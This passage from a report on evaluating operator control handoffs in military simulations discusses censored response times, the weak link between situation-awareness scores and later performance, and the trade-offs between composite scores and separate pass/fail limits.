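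An average response time can easily omit runs that the simulator stopped before the crew responded. If four crews respond in 8, 10, 12 and 14 seconds and a fifth hasn't responded when the run stops at 30 seconds, the average of the four recorded times is 11 seconds, which is misleading because it leaves out the slowest crew. The results should list the fifth crew's time as "more than 30 seconds".

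### Do the scores predict anything?

A handoff score should predict how well the mission goes afterwards. Searches found no military study that tested whether a handoff measure does this, though one may exist in restricted reports. The nearest substitutes are studies of awareness and workload in general.

*Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (Loft, Jooste and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulator study that did not involve a handoff. Participants tracked other vessels, answered questions from SAGAT, a measure of situation awareness, and rated their workload. When a participant's workload rating rose, their later performance got worse. People with higher SAGAT scores performed better than people with lower ones, but changes in a participant's own score did not predict their later performance. SAGAT may therefore be better for identifying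 good operators than for predicting when a particular operator is about to make a mistake.

Across many tasks, the link between awareness and performance is weak. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which draws on 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

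Part of the dispute is about method. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticised an earlier synthesis for scoring and selecting results by statistical significance, which makes effects look larger than they are.

Civilian medicine has scores designed for handovers. *Psychometric Analysis of the Spanish-Language Version of the Instrument* tested one on 147 handovers of critically ill patients and classified 117 as unsafe. The score's items had an internal consistency of 0.87 out of 1, which suggests that they measure something in common but doesn't establish that patients did worse after a low-scoring handover.

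If a handoff score had a correlation of 0.26 with later performance, a military validation study would need about 114 independent crews for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few trials could include that many, but several could pool their results if they defined their measures the same way. Until then, belief error and the control gap are worth measuring because they describe the failure directly, whether or not they predict anything else.

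### One score or several limits

Designers choosing between two consoles would like a single score to compare them. Liang and colleagues recommend a composite score for driving research that combines objective measures with the driver's experience, weighted by design goals or participants' preferences. Relying on one measure can mislead. A driver can achieve a long minimum time to collision, which some researchers treat as the mark of a good takeover, by braking abruptly.

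Composite scores can hide a serious failure, though, and their weights are a matter of judgement. Suppose a score adds one penalty point for each second of authority gap and one for every 10 percentage points of the receiver's belief error. The fast transfer between East and West then scores 4.8 and the slow one 6.0, so the fast one ranks better. Doubling the weight on belief error changes the scores to 9.2 and 6.0, which reverses the ranking.

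Michailovs describes a more defensible composite, the "Tactical Picture Error", which adds up the errors in a team's estimates of other vessels' positions, weighting important vessels more heavily and penalizing delay. Its main components are all distances, whereas seconds without a controller and mismatched switches have no common unit.

Separate limits avoid that problem, and a team can base them on the mission. For a drone at a safe height, the team might allow a control gap of 10 seconds, a belief error of 10%, a deviation of 50 metres and no mismatch in any setting that affects the flight path. The fast transfer breaks the first three limits, while the slow one breaks only the last, which the team could fix by copying the commanded height before control passes. Near the ground, even a 6-second gap might be too long, so the slow transfer could fail there.

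Limits have drawbacks too. If a good console has an independent 5% chance of failing each of six limits through bad luck, it will fail at least one 26% of the time. Pass-or-fail scoring also treats a gap of 10.1 seconds very differently from one of 9.9. It seems best to use limits to decide whether a console is safe enough, and a composite only to choose among consoles that pass them all. Either way, the team should publish the separate scores so that others can apply their own weights.
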